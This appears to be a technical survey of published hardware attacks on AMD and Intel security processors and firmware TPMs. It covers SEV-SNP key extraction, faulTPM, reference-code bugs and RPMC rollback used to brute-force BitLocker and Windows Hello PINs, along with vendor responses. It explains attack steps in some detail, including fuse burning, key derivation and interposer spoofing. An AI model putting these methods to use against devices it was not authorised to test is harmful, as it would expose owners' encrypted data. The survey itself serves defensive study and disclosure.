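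The chip computes the VCEK from a base secret that AMD burns into it at manufacture. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. For version v, the chip hashes the secret 255 − v times, so newer firmware gets a secret that has gone through fewer rounds of hashing. Here is the same scheme with only four versions, a base secret of 5, and a toy hash that squares a number and takes the remainder after division by 97:

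| Firmware version | Rounds of hashing | Secret the firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 43 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose version 1 has a flaw that lets an attacker steal its secret, 43. Squaring 43 modulo 97 gives 6, the secret for version 0, so the attacker can also forge reports for version 0. Computing version 2's secret, 25, from 43 would require reversing the hash, which is easy in this example but infeasible with SHA-384, the hash AMD uses. If AMD repairs the flaw in version 2, customers who require version 2 are safe again. The real scheme repeats this process for several parts of the firmware, each with its own version number. AMD lets newer firmware compute the older secrets because SEV-SNP allows a server to report a lower version for compatibility.

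All of this depends on the attacker not learning the base secret. The ROM code reads the version number from a label in the firmware file, which AMD normally signs. Once a glitch has made the ROM code accept the attacker's key, the attacker can set any version number. Buhren and colleagues set it to 255, and the ROM code released the least-hashed secrets. From these they derived the Zen 3 chip's keys for every combination of versions, including versions that AMD had not yet released. The attacker needs only one successful glitch, and the stolen secrets remain useful after any later update.

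Buhren and colleagues propose computing the key from a hash of the firmware itself instead of its version number. The attacker's software would then receive a key that matched only that software. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the key, and a server could no longer report an older version.

### The same secret without opening the case

Five years later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) described a software-only attack that extracted the base secret from AMD's Zen 3 server processors (Milan). The attack requires full control of the server and the ability to rewrite its flash chip. An administrator can rewrite the chip remotely, through the controller that data centres use to manage servers.

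The first part of their attack, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Some early Milan firmware was encrypted, and AMD's signature covered only the encrypted form. Shen and Qin tampered with the decryption key so that correctly signed firmware decrypted into different code, starting with an instruction that jumped to their own. In 2021, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number. The ROM code still accepts the old firmware, so an attacker can reinstall it, but at this stage they receive only the secrets for the lowest version, as AMD intended when it designed the versioned keys.

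The second part, BadFuse, gets around them. The base secret is stored in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn to change a 0 permanently into a 1. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading these fuses but not from burning them. Shen and Qin burned one bit at a time, restarted the server, and looked at the resulting VCEK. The key changed only if the bit had been 0, so repeating this for all 256 bits revealed the whole secret. This ruins the chip's own copy, but the attacker can still sign with the recovered original. They also found a method that burns the hash of the attacker's public key into the chip, so that the ROM code accepts firmware labelled version 255 and no glitch is needed.

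*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, concludes from this work that the VCEK is exactly as strong as the hardware and firmware around it. The software attack also removes most of the labour for an owner who wants to forge reports, since nobody has to fit a microcontroller into each server.

### AMD's response and newer processors

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first part a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware makes impossible. This is true of a server that runs modern firmware, but the attacker chooses which firmware to install. AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy. A verifier who distrusts the owner of a Milan processor still can't rely on the reported firmware version, however recent it is.

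AMD's general answer to the voltage glitch is that SEV's threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to withstand, excludes physical ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for planning no remedy for an attack on the server's memory. Yet an early description of SEV, which Buhren and colleagues quote, said that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access a customer's data. Some administrators can open the servers, which would let them attempt physical attacks. However, AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* did rate the same kind of glitch as high severity when researchers used it against firmware TPMs.

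Shen and Qin found that the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it, which stops MilanLaunchy. They demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan.

It is less clear how well newer chips resist glitches. According to Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), which summarises an AMD notice, integrity checks in newer EPYC processors "may deter" the attack. AMD published a second notice the same day, about researchers who reported using voltage glitching to run their own code on the Secure Processor of a Zen 4 desktop chip, the Ryzen 8600G. According to Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model. The desktop result shows that the Zen 4 generation as a whole had not solved the problem, though it doesn't prove that Zen 4 server chips are vulnerable.

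In August 2026 AMD disclosed another physical attack that might let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor, this time in server chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) credits Shen with the report but does not describe the method or mention extracted keys. AMD again considered the attack out of scope but had already released firmware updates as an extra precaution, starting in November 2025. The update for Milan left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a verifier can't use that number to check whether a Milan server has the update.

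## faulTPM: reading the whole state of an AMD firmware TPM

The AMD Secure Processor, which signs attestation reports in server chips, also runs the firmware TPM in AMD's desktop and laptop chips, so anyone who can run their own code on that processor can use it to attack the TPM. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the voltage glitch described in the previous section to run their own code on the processor, then read everything the TPM had stored. To their knowledge, this was the first such attack on a widely used TPM. Earlier attacks had obtained individual secrets, such as a disk key read from the bus or a signing key worked out from how long signing took.

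### From one secret to the TPM's memory

AMD's firmware TPM stores its state in a file on the mainboard's flash chip. It encrypts each entry with a storage key and adds an authentication code computed with a second key, the integrity key. Someone without the integrity key cannot produce a matching code for a changed entry.

The TPM computes both keys from a 128-bit secret that differs from processor to processor. The secret sits in the protected memory of a cryptographic unit inside the Secure Processor. Firmware can tell the unit to use the secret as a key but cannot read it. To find out how the TPM gets from the secret to the two keys, Jacob and colleagues altered a driver so that it logged every cryptographic operation. They found five steps:

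1. The unit decrypts a fixed constant, using the secret as the key. The result is a seed.
2. A standard function derives two 256-bit values from the seed, one for encryption and one for authentication.
3. The firmware mixes into each value a hash of the public key that belongs to the TPM program's signature.
4. It also mixes in the identification number under which the TPM program runs.
5. The first 128 bits of one value become the storage key, and the whole of the other becomes the integrity key.

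Steps 3 and 4 presumably ensure that a different program on the same processor gets different keys. But the public key and the identification number are not secret, so anyone who has the seed can do the remaining steps on another computer.

The attacker therefore needs only the seed. Jacob and colleagues wrote a small program that runs in place of AMD's boot loader after a successful glitch. It performs step 1 without needing Windows to start, then sends the result over the flash chip's wires, where a logic analyser records it.

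On Zen 2 and older chips, the researchers could also recover the secret itself, because of an oversight in the cryptographic unit. The unit stores keys in 16-byte slots and doesn't allow protected slots to be read, but it accepted keys that began in the middle of a slot. The researchers made it encrypt a message with a key made of 15 known bytes from an unprotected slot and one byte of the secret. They then tried all 256 possible values of that byte to see which gave the same result. Moving the start of the key along by one byte let them find the next byte in the same way. The whole secret has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, but this method finds it in 16 rounds of at most 256 trials each.

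Zen 3 chips reject such keys, but this didn't stop the attack. The constant in step 1 never changes, so the seed is as useful as the secret.

### Why the PCR and PIN conditions fail

With the storage key, the attacker can decrypt the TPM's state. Most of the sealed secrets are in encrypted packages on the computer's disk, but the state contains what the attacker needs to open them.

The TPM standard arranges keys and sealed secrets as objects in a tree. The TPM encrypts each object with a key derived from its parent's random value and the object's own public part. The top of the tree is a primary key, and AMD's TPM keeps a copy of it in its stored state by default. Jacob and colleagues wrote a program that tries every consecutive 256-bit value in the decrypted state as the parent's random value. For each one, it computes the authentication code that the encrypted object should have. When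 the code matches, the program has found the parent's value and can derive the encryption key.

This calculation doesn't use the PCR values or the PIN. The PCR condition is in the unencrypted part of the package, and the value for checking the PIN is in the encrypted part, next to the secret. In normal use, the TPM releases the secret only if these match the current PCRs and the PIN the user typed. An attacker who decrypts the package on another computer skips both this check and the limit on wrong guesses.

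Putting the PCR values into the encryption wouldn't help much, because they are not secret. Encrypting with a key computed from a PIN, which is secret, would give some protection. Jacob and colleagues considered adding this to the TPM standard but saw two problems. The standard lets software unlock a secret with either a PIN or some other condition, which would no longer work if the PIN were part of the key. The slow hashing that makes PINs harder to guess might be too much work for a small discrete TPM. For now, the program that uses the TPM has to add this protection.

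### Three machines and US$195

Jacob and colleagues carried out the complete attack on three machines: a Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro laptop with a Zen 3 processor, and two desktops with the same model of ASRock mainboard, one with a Zen 3 processor and one with a Zen 2. To check the result, they used a volume master key from a sealed package to decrypt a disk that BitLocker had protected in its default TPM-only mode. This was the first published attack on disk encryption backed by a firmware TPM.

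The parts cost about US$195, including US$120 for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. Once the researchers had some practice, a new device took them two to three hours, and they thought they could automate the tuning they still did by hand. The steps from the secret to the keys were the same on every device they tested, though three machines are a small sample.

A second attack on the same machine takes about 15 minutes, because the secret never changes. The attacker copies the flash chip again and decrypts the new state. An attacker could therefore do the slow work of extracting the secret before a new laptop reaches its user, then copy the flash contents later, which software can sometimes do without anyone opening the case. Clearing the TPM would give it new keys, but it would presumably encrypt them with the same storage key.

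Disk encryption is meant to protect laptops that have been lost or stolen, so it should withstand an attacker who can take the machine apart and keep it for hours. Jacob and colleagues give the examples of a journalist protecting sources and an employee travelling with a company's designs. Readers of Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* objected that someone who has a disassembled PC for several hours is a bigger problem than this attack, which is true if the disk isn't encrypted.

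### Older chips and AMD's reply

First-generation Zen chips and their Zen+ revision are easier targets because a flaw in their read-only boot code, which AMD cannot repair, lets an attacker run code without a glitch. The attacker only has to write suitable data to the flash chip, which software with administrator rights can sometimes do. Jacob and colleagues extracted the secrets from these chips too, but didn't decrypt the TPM state because the older TPM program stores it in a different format, which they had not worked out. They regarded working it out as a matter of diligence, and argued that even Microsoft's "opportunistic attacker" could then carry out the attack. This is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate it.

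AMD told Tom's Hardware that the work appeared to use vulnerabilities from the 2021 glitch research, and that physical attacks were typically outside the scope of processor security. It promised new protections in future products and said it was still examining the possible threats. The glitch was indeed not new, but the earlier researchers had not looked at the TPM.

Jacob and colleagues saw no effective remedy for the chips already sold. Hiding the exposed wires would only delay an attacker, who could disturb the power supply at another point. AMD could change the constant or the format of the stored state, but the attacker could work out the new version the same way. According to the researchers, the glitch exposes every secret that the Secure Processor's firmware can use, so new firmware would have no unexposed secret from which to make a safe key.

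The researchers wrote that Intel had added circuits that detect glitches, as the earlier AMD work had recommended, but they did not test those circuits. Their claim was more cautious than the Tom's Hardware report, which said that, according to them, Intel's security processor prevents this kind of attack. They also tested no AMD processor newer than Zen 3. The glitch on the Zen 4 desktop chip mentioned in the previous section would give an attacker the same starting point, but reading the TPM would then depend on how that generation derives its keys. In their 2026 study, Werling and colleagues still describe firmware TPMs from AMD and Intel as keeping their state on the flash chip, encrypted with keys unique to the device.

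### PINs that survive a broken TPM

A PIN can still protect a disk after the TPM has failed if the disk-encryption software uses the PIN as part of the encryption, as BitLocker does. An attacker who reads the state of a firmware TPM doesn't have to wait for the owner to type the PIN, but gets only the encrypted intermediate key that Quéré had recorded, and then has to guess the PIN on another computer.

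systemd-cryptenroll, part of the systemd software that many Linux distributions use, sets up TPM unlocking for encrypted disks. When Jacob and colleagues read its code, they found that it sealed a random 256-bit secret that unlocks the disk directly. Users could set a PIN, but only the TPM checked it. This design fits a warning in Debian's copy of the manual page that wrong PINs count towards the TPM's own lockout, which can shut users out for a long time.

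| Protection | What the attacker finds in the sealed package | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| BitLocker, TPM only | The volume master key | Nothing |
| BitLocker, TPM and PIN | An encrypted intermediate key | Guess the PIN |
| systemd-cryptenroll, TPM only | The secret that unlocks the disk | Nothing |
| systemd-cryptenroll, TPM and PIN | The secret that unlocks the disk | Nothing |

How much BitLocker's extra layer is worth depends on the PIN. Jacob and colleagues assumed that one graphics card could test around 1,000 PINs a second, against one every ten minutes on a discrete TPM that still works. Combining these speeds with a US government estimate of how predictably people choose passwords gives the following times:

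| PIN or passphrase | Guesses needed | Firmware TPM, state known | Discrete TPM, still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 512 | Half a second | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33,000 | 33 seconds | 7 months |
| 10 characters | 2.1 million | 35 minutes | 40 years |
| 20 characters | 69 billion | 2 years | 1.3 million years |

These times apply to PINs and passphrases that people think up themselves. Ten letters and digits chosen at random have about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 26 million years. A six-digit PIN could still be found within minutes, even if it was chosen at random.

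faulTPM concludes that a numeric PIN with a vulnerable firmware TPM gives less protection than a reasonable passphrase with no TPM. If the passphrases are equally strong, though, having a TPM is better. For example, a thief who tricks the owner into revealing the passphrase can decrypt a disk on any computer if there is no TPM. With a working TPM, the thief has to start the approved version of Windows and then get past the Windows login. A thief who can read the TPM's state can bypass this protection.

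Few private users are likely to have such a passphrase. To set a start-up PIN, they have to change a Windows policy setting and run a command-line tool, and to allow letters in it, they have to make a second policy change. Jacob and colleagues proposed that Microsoft offer the option during normal BitLocker setup and suggest a passphrase whenever it detects a firmware TPM.

They also told the systemd developers about the problem before publication and recommended making the PIN part of the passphrase that unlocks the disk. The developers answered quickly, but their changes to the program do not seem to include this. In January 2023, a change to systemd's code (Roberts 2023, *tpm2*) added a random value to the PIN and hashed the two together 10,000 times before passing the result to the TPM. This makes it harder to guess a PIN, for example from a recording of an encrypted session with the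 TPM. It does not help against faulTPM, because the TPM still holds a secret that unlocks the disk without the PIN.

In May 2026, the Hacker News commenter pregnenolone wrote that a proposal to make the disk key depend on the PIN had still not been adopted. A forum comment is weak evidence, and the developers may have acted since. Another commenter doubted that such a design could work, because an administrator could no longer help a user who had forgotten the PIN. BitLocker avoids this problem with its recovery key, and Linux disk encryption can also have several ways to unlock the same disk.

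### Choosing between firmware and discrete TPMs

Jacob and colleagues prefer a firmware TPM to a discrete one for a laptop that unlocks its disk without a PIN. A glitching attack on the firmware TPM takes hours, while eavesdropping on a discrete TPM may take only minutes.

In all other cases, Jacob and colleagues recommend a discrete TPM. They knew of no attack that had read the whole state of one, so private keys that should never leave the TPM are safer there. Its limit on wrong guesses also still holds, so even a four-digit PIN gives real protection against a thief. However, someone has to enter the PIN at every start, which they considered a serious obstacle for servers.

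The first reason was already somewhat weaker than it sounds, because ROCA had made keys in many Infineon TPMs vulnerable to factoring. But factoring one key would have cost, on average, about a hundred times as much as the parts for the glitching attack.

The advice is also written for an owner who wants to keep others out. A verifier who distrusts the owner has to compare the weaknesses that the owner could exploit. The owner of a discrete TPM can reset it and replay approved measurements. A firmware TPM has no reset wire, but an owner who breaks into the processor that runs it gets both the keys and control over the measurements.

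### From the TPM's state to a forged quote

Jacob and colleagues extracted sealed secrets, but they did not report extracting an endorsement or attestation key, and they did not forge a quote. An attacker could very likely extract those keys and forge quotes, but that is an inference.

According to the researchers, the attack gives access to the TPM's complete internal state. Werling and colleagues quote Microsoft's hardware requirements, which list a TPM's seeds among the state it may keep in external memory. The TPM can regenerate the same primary keys from these seeds each time, and the endorsement key is normally one of them, so an attacker with the right seed could compute its private half. An attestation key is either another primary key or an encrypted package in the tree. In the second case, the attacker could open the package like a sealed disk key, and the private key is in the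 same field as a sealed secret would be.

The experiment leaves one gap, since nobody showed that the seed for AMD's endorsement keys is in the file on the flash chip. If AMD derived those keys from some other secret in the processor, the attacker would have to extract that secret too. But the researchers state that the glitch exposes every secret available to the firmware, which would include this one.

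An attacker with the endorsement key could run a software imitation of the TPM on any computer and have it sign any PCR values. Unlike the imitation in Gedela and Yaswanth's test, this one could present a genuine certificate from the manufacturer.

If the verifier kept a list of each machine's key, the owner would have to break into every processor separately. At two to three hours each, a hundred machines would take 200 to 300 hours, which is a lot of work for a gamer but not for a company.

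Updating the firmware after an attack wouldn't restore trust, because the firmware TPM's keys don't depend on a version number, unlike the versioned keys in AMD's newer server chips. An updated TPM program with the same public key and identification number gets the same storage and integrity keys, so the attacker can read any new keys the program saves. The integrity key also lets the attacker write to the state, for instance to reset the count of wrong PINs to zero.

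### Software flaws in TPM code

A firmware TPM is a program, so attackers can also exploit bugs in it without touching the hardware. Cfir Cohen, a security researcher at Google, disclosed one such bug in AMD's TPM in January 2018, in *AMD PSP fTPM Remote Code Execution*.

The program copied data from an endorsement-key certificate into a fixed-size space in memory without properly checking the data's length. A specially made certificate could overflow that space and overwrite the address from which the program would continue, letting the attacker choose which instructions ran next. Ordinary programs can defend against this by placing a marker value in memory that reveals overwriting, preventing data from being executed as code, and loading at unpredictable addresses. Firmware Security's *AMD PSP vuln* (2018) quotes text saying that, as far as Cohen knew, AMD's security processor had none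 of these defences. The Register's *Security hole in AMD CPUs' hidden secure processor revealed ahead of patches* (2018) called exploitation trivial for that reason.

The word "remote" in the title caused some confusion. Cohen explained in a follow-up message, also quoted by Firmware Security, that it meant running code on the TPM from the main processor, and that the attacker still needed local access to the computer. The Register said the attack required physical access, but security specialist Dino Dai Zovi told the publication that privileged access to the computer was enough to put the certificate in place. Malware with administrator rights could therefore have attempted the attack. AMD fixed the flaw with firmware updates.

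Two months later, Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) described more ways to compromise the same processor. The MASTERKEY flaw let an attacker install altered firmware on it despite AMD's signature check. This usually required administrator rights but no physical access. By misusing commands that the security processor accepts from the rest of the computer, attackers could exploit two other flaws, RYZENFALL and FALLOUT, to run code on it or in a highly privileged mode of the main processor. faulTPM starts from code running on the security processor, so flaws like these might have exposed the TPM's state without any glitching, although the summary covers access to the processor and not its TPM.

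Cohen had searched the parts that AMD wrote itself. Much of the code in a typical TPM comes from the reference implementation that the Trusted Computing Group publishes as part of the standard, and Cohen noted that most manufacturers build on it. A mistake in this reference code can therefore appear in both firmware and discrete TPMs from different manufacturers.

The security company Quarkslab disclosed two such mistakes in early 2023 (CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018). A malformed command could make a TPM write or read two bytes past the end of the memory set aside for the command. The faulty code handled parameter encryption, which protects secrets from listeners on the bus. Even a two-byte overwrite can crash a TPM or, in the worst case, let an attacker run code on it.

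CVE-2025-2884, another error of this kind, followed in 2025. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes it as a read beyond the permitted memory, which might let an attacker see data stored in the TPM or stop the TPM from working. AMD believes its firmware TPMs are affected. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, ordinary applications can trigger the error by sending malicious commands, so an attacker may not need administrator rights. The attacker sees whatever lies next to the permitted memory, which may not include anything valuable.

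Unlike the glitch, errors in TPM code can usually be fixed with an update. Until they are, an attacker can try to exploit them on thousands of machines at once.

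## Restoring old firmware TPM state to guess PINs

An attacker who copies a firmware TPM's encrypted state and later writes the copy back can reset the count of wrong PINs and keep guessing, unless the computer detects that the state is old. In *Hello Again*, Werling and colleagues used this attack to find the PINs of two locked laptops, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor. Unlike faulTPM, it doesn't require running code on the security processor, and it reveals none of the TPM's keys.

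### Writing back an old copy

The TPM's count protects two kinds of PIN in Windows. BitLocker's start-up PIN, which normally has at least six digits, protects the disk key before Windows starts. Windows Hello, the Windows 11 sign-in system, uses a PIN at the lock screen, after the computer has decrypted the disk, and this PIN can be as short as four digits.

Werling and colleagues first tried the simplest attack on nine computers. They copied the contents of the flash chip, started the computer and changed the TPM's state, for example by entering a wrong PIN. They then shut the computer down, wrote the old contents back and checked the count at the next start.

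| Computer | Year | Processor | Flash chip with protected counters | Old copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel NUC6i3SYK | 2015 | Intel | No | Rejected |
| ASUS TUF Gaming B450-Plus desktop | 2019 | AMD, Zen 2 | No | Accepted |
| Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro | 2021 | AMD, Zen 3 | Yes | Rejected |
| Lenovo ThinkPad T15 Gen 2 | 2021 | Intel | Yes | Rejected |
| MSI PRO B760M-P desktop | 2024 | Intel | No | Rejected |
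| MSI PRO B850-P desktop | 2024 | AMD, Zen 5 | No | Accepted |
| Framework Laptop 13 | 2024 | Intel | Yes | Rejected |
| HP OmniBook 3 | 2025 | AMD | Yes | Rejected |
| Acer Aspire 14 AI | 2025 | Intel | No | Rejected |

Seven of the nine machines detected the old copy and started with an empty TPM instead. Windows then prompted for the BitLocker recovery key, and the Hello PIN no longer worked. The two AMD desktops accepted the copy, and the count of wrong PINs returned to its earlier value. On such a machine, the attacker needs only a device for reading and writing flash chips.

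After testing three more desktops, the researchers now think that AMD processors probably have no protection of their own against restoring an old copy. The conference version of the paper assumed that they did, because the IdeaPad rejected the old copy and was listed as having no protected counters. After the deadline, the researchers found that its flash chip did have such counters, which the manufacturer sells under another name. Two machines are a small sample, but they come from different mainboard makers and were released five years apart.

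Intel's processors seem to have their own protection, since all three Intel machines without protected counters rejected the old copy. This fits earlier research by Dmitry Sklyarov, who wrote that Intel's Management Engine uses a timer-based counter when the flash chip has no counter.

Microsoft has long known about the risk of rollback, and its hardware rules for Windows 11 require protection against it on certain platforms, including AMD systems with "Zen 2 (4000 series) or newer" processors. The Zen 5 desktop appears to fall under this rule and break it. The rule may not cover the Zen 2 desktop, which has a 3000-series processor.

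### Counters that should only go up

The protected counters in the table are Replay Protected Monotonic Counters (RPMC). Intel published the design in 2013, and JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, adopted it in 2021. A flash chip with RPMC has several counters that software can raise by one but should never be able to lower.

The processor saves the counter's value inside the encrypted TPM state and raises the counter whenever it saves a new version of that state. Each time it starts, it compares the value in the state with the value in the chip. In the simplified example below, both values begin at 7. The last column shows what happens if an attacker prevents the chip from receiving the command to raise the counter.

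| Event | Value in the saved state | Chip's counter, normally | Chip's counter, command blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker copies the flash contents | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The attacker enters wrong PINs, and the TPM saves its state | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| The attacker writes the copy back and restarts | 7 | 8, so the processor rejects the state | 7, so the processor accepts it |

The counter is in the flash chip, outside the processor, so the two chips must be able to authenticate each other's messages. They share a secret root key, which the flash chip accepts only once for each counter. Each time the processor starts, it sends the flash chip four bytes, and both chips combine these with the root key to compute a session key. They use the session key to add an authentication code to their messages. The standard calls this code a signature, although both chips hold the same key.

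The processor signs its commands. A command to raise the counter includes the current value, so an attacker can't record the command and reuse it. A command to read the counter includes a 12-byte tag, which should be different each time and has the same purpose as the nonce in a quote. The chip returns the tag, the counter's value and a signature over both.

The chip doesn't sign its other answers. After a command to raise the counter, it reports only whether it is busy, has finished or has found an error, and anyone who controls the wires can fake that report. The processor should therefore read the counter again with a new tag and check the signed answer before relying on the new value.

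### The answer that AMD's firmware does not check

Intel's firmware reads the counter again after raising it. Werling and colleagues recorded the traffic on an AMD laptop while someone entered a wrong Windows Hello PIN, and found that AMD's firmware doesn't reread the counter and instead accepts the unsigned report that the command succeeded.

To exploit this, the researchers removed the laptop's flash chip and put an interposer between the chip and the mainboard. The interposer consists mainly of a fast switch and a microcontroller that costs about US$5. Most traffic passes straight through. When the microcontroller detects the first byte of a command to raise the counter, it disconnects the processor from the flash chip. The chip receives only a fragment of the command and ignores it, while the microcontroller sends the processor a success response.

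The attacker doesn't need a key for this, because at the next start the flash chip signs its counter's true value with the correct tag, and that value matches the old copy. The attack should therefore work with RPMC chips from any manufacturer. The researchers saw the same unchecked commands on AMD machines that use Microsoft's Pluton as their TPM, and they expect the attack to work there too, but they did not demonstrate it. AMD can fix the flaw with new firmware that reads the counter again, as Intel's does.

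### A flash chip that reveals its session key

On an Intel machine, the attacker needs the session key to forge the signed answer. A voltage glitch can extract this key from flash chips made by Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market for this type of memory.

Werling and colleagues sent the chip the command that sets up a session key, then briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage. When they then asked for the chip's status, it sometimes returned the new key, even if the command had no valid signature. They think the chip computes the key in the same small piece of memory it uses for status reports, and that the voltage drop stops it from clearing that memory. With their best settings, they could extract a key in about a second. Both Winbond models they tested had the flaw, as did a chip in a commercial laptop.

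The processor should send a different four-byte value at each start, so that a stolen session key stops working at the next one. Intel's firmware always sends the value 1, so the session key never changes and an attacker needs to glitch the chip only once. Without this mistake, an attacker could in principle repeat the glitch at every start while the interposer reported that the chip was busy. That would have been harder for the researchers, because their first board, which could glitch the chip during start-up, did not work reliably at the speed of the Framework laptop's connection. They built a faster board without the glitching circuit and gave it the key they had already extracted.

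Two Macronix chips and one GigaDevice chip did not leak keys. But with the right timing, about one in ten glitches made the GigaDevice chip return a counter value that was always lower than the real one, with the correct tag and a valid signature. These false values were partly random, and the researchers found no practical way to use them. They tried only voltage glitches, so all three chips might still be vulnerable to other methods, such as electromagnetic pulses.

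### Two PINs found by trial

The researchers tested the AMD flaw on a locked HP OmniBook 3 with an encrypted disk. They connected the laptop to a device that captured its screen and sent keystrokes, controlled by a program that could read the login screen. Windows allows five Hello PIN attempts before it demands a restart, and after the fourth it also requires the user to type a fixed string. The program entered five PINs and restarted the laptop, and the interposer wrote the old TPM state back. The laptop then allowed five more guesses immediately. The TPM's lockout did not take effect, and neither did the delays of several minutes that Windows adds after repeated restarts.

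The program started at 1000 and reached the correct PIN, 1235, on the 236th attempt. This took 57 minutes, not counting 22 minutes lost when the program got stuck and the researchers had to free it. At that rate of 4.14 PINs a minute, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 40 hours. If the program kept getting stuck as often, the full search would take about 56 hours.

They tested the Winbond flaw on a Framework Laptop 13 with an Intel processor and a BitLocker PIN. BitLocker's start-up screen doesn't add a limit on guesses, so the attacker gets the TPM's full allowance of 32 after each restart. The program again needed 236 attempts, from 123222 to 123457, and took 6 minutes 55 seconds, a rate of 34.1 PINs a minute. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 20 days and more than 31,000 restarts.

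The researchers chose both PINs and started guessing close to them, so the tests show how fast the attacks can guess, and the longer times are extrapolations. The pairing of flaw and PIN was arbitrary, according to the paper, and either flaw should work against either kind of PIN.

| Digits | TPM's limit working, one guess per 10 minutes | Hello PIN with rollback | BitLocker PIN with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
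| 4 | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

These times are worst cases. Finding a randomly chosen PIN takes half as long on average, and an attacker who tries popular PINs first would often be quicker. The ten-minute interval comes from Microsoft's documentation, but three of the tested laptops required a two-hour wait for each further guess. That would make every time in the second column 12 times as long but would not affect the attack.

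A thief would also have to do some delicate work. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports that the researchers changed firmware settings on both laptops to slow the connection to the flash chip, because their boards couldn't keep up at full speed. The Hacker News had found no reports of such attacks outside the laboratory. However, the researchers have published their board designs and software, so others don't have to develop their own.

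A thief who guesses the PIN may gain more than the laptop's files, because a Hello PIN can also unlock keys tied to the device and sign the user in to an employer's systems. Microsoft counts the business version of Hello as two-factor authentication, with the device as one of the factors, so in some configurations the thief would need only the laptop and the PIN.

A faster attack on Hello may be possible. If the thief had a copy of the sealed package holding the user's Hello key, for example because the disk wasn't encrypted, they could start their own operating system and send guesses directly to the TPM. They would get 32 guesses per restart instead of five. The researchers had not tried this.

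### Longer PINs and new firmware

The researchers told AMD about the unchecked command in February 2026 and later proposed two ways to fix it. AMD confirmed the flaw on 17 November, just after the paper came out. According to 凤凰网's *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年：如今只需20天* (2026), a Chinese news report, AMD's advisory lists the flaw as CVE-2026-43613, with a severity of 5.1 out of 10. AMD plans to release fixes for most of the affected processors between November 2026 and February 2027. WinFuture's *TU Berlin* (2026) notes that PC and mainboard makers then have to pass the fixes on to users.

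The advisory, as 凤凰网 describes it, concerns the failure to check that a counter has risen. Fixing that can't help the two desktops, because their flash chips have no such counters. The researchers told AMD about those machines only in November. On Linux, owners can often check whether an AMD computer uses RPMC, but until AMD's fixes arrive, some form of rollback probably works whether it does or not.

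The researchers first contacted Winbond in January 2025, about an earlier form of the glitch. Winbond has since said its engineers are evaluating the problem and may revise the chip, but it has given no date. Chips already sold will presumably keep the flaw. Intel considers its constant value a weakness, not a vulnerability, because it only helps someone who has already extracted a key from the flash chip. The researchers agree but suggest that Intel go back to its own timer-based protection on machines with Winbond chips. AMD probably has no such protection to go back to.

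Microsoft rated the attack on Hello as moderate and below its threshold for an immediate fix, but agreed to raise the recommended minimum for Hello PINs from four digits to six. That would increase the maximum time needed to guess a PIN from 40 hours to 168 days. In idw's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Berlin, the researchers advise people to add at least two digits to existing PINs and to use at least eight digits for new ones.

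Longer PINs help against this attack because every guess still has to go through the TPM, with a restart after every few guesses. By contrast, an attacker using faulTPM could make 1,000 guesses a second and try all eight-digit BitLocker PINs in about 28 hours.

The researchers also want Windows to lock the TPM permanently after 32 wrong PINs, as iPhones can do. They argue that a user who has failed 32 times is unlikely to remember the PIN on the next try and can reset it through a Microsoft account. This would end slow guessing by thieves who don't tamper with the hardware. It wouldn't stop a rollback, because the lock would be stored in the state that the attacker replaces with an older copy.

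### Old state and old firmware

Restoring old TPM state does not help an attacker forge a quote, because the state does not include the PCRs that record the start-up, and restoring it does not reveal a signing key. During the attack on the OmniBook, the TPM released the disk key at every restart, so the PCRs that Windows relies on must have held their approved values, and a quote of them would have been accurate.

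RPMC also protects firmware settings in the flash chip, such as whether Secure Boot is on. An attacker who restored an old setting might start software that the current setting forbids. But a verifier who checks PCR 7 could notice the change.

Old firmware is a more serious problem for attestation. A device that refuses outdated versions must store the lowest version it may accept, and an attacker who can restore an earlier copy of that record can make the device accept an older one. A verifier could still recognize the old version by its measurement and reject it, as with old boot managers. But if the old firmware runs on the component that signs the reports, the attacker can exploit a known flaw in it and then put any version in the reports.

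Werling and colleagues note that a manufacturer could use RPMC to store the lowest acceptable firmware version, though they found no product that does. Such a product could inherit both flaws described above, and it would also be vulnerable to counter overflow. The counters have 32 bits, and on all five chips the researchers tested, a counter at its maximum of 4,294,967,295 returned to zero at the next command. An attacker could use this to restore an old copy of a TPM's state once before having to go through all the values again, but if the counter stored a firmware version, every earlier release would become acceptable again.

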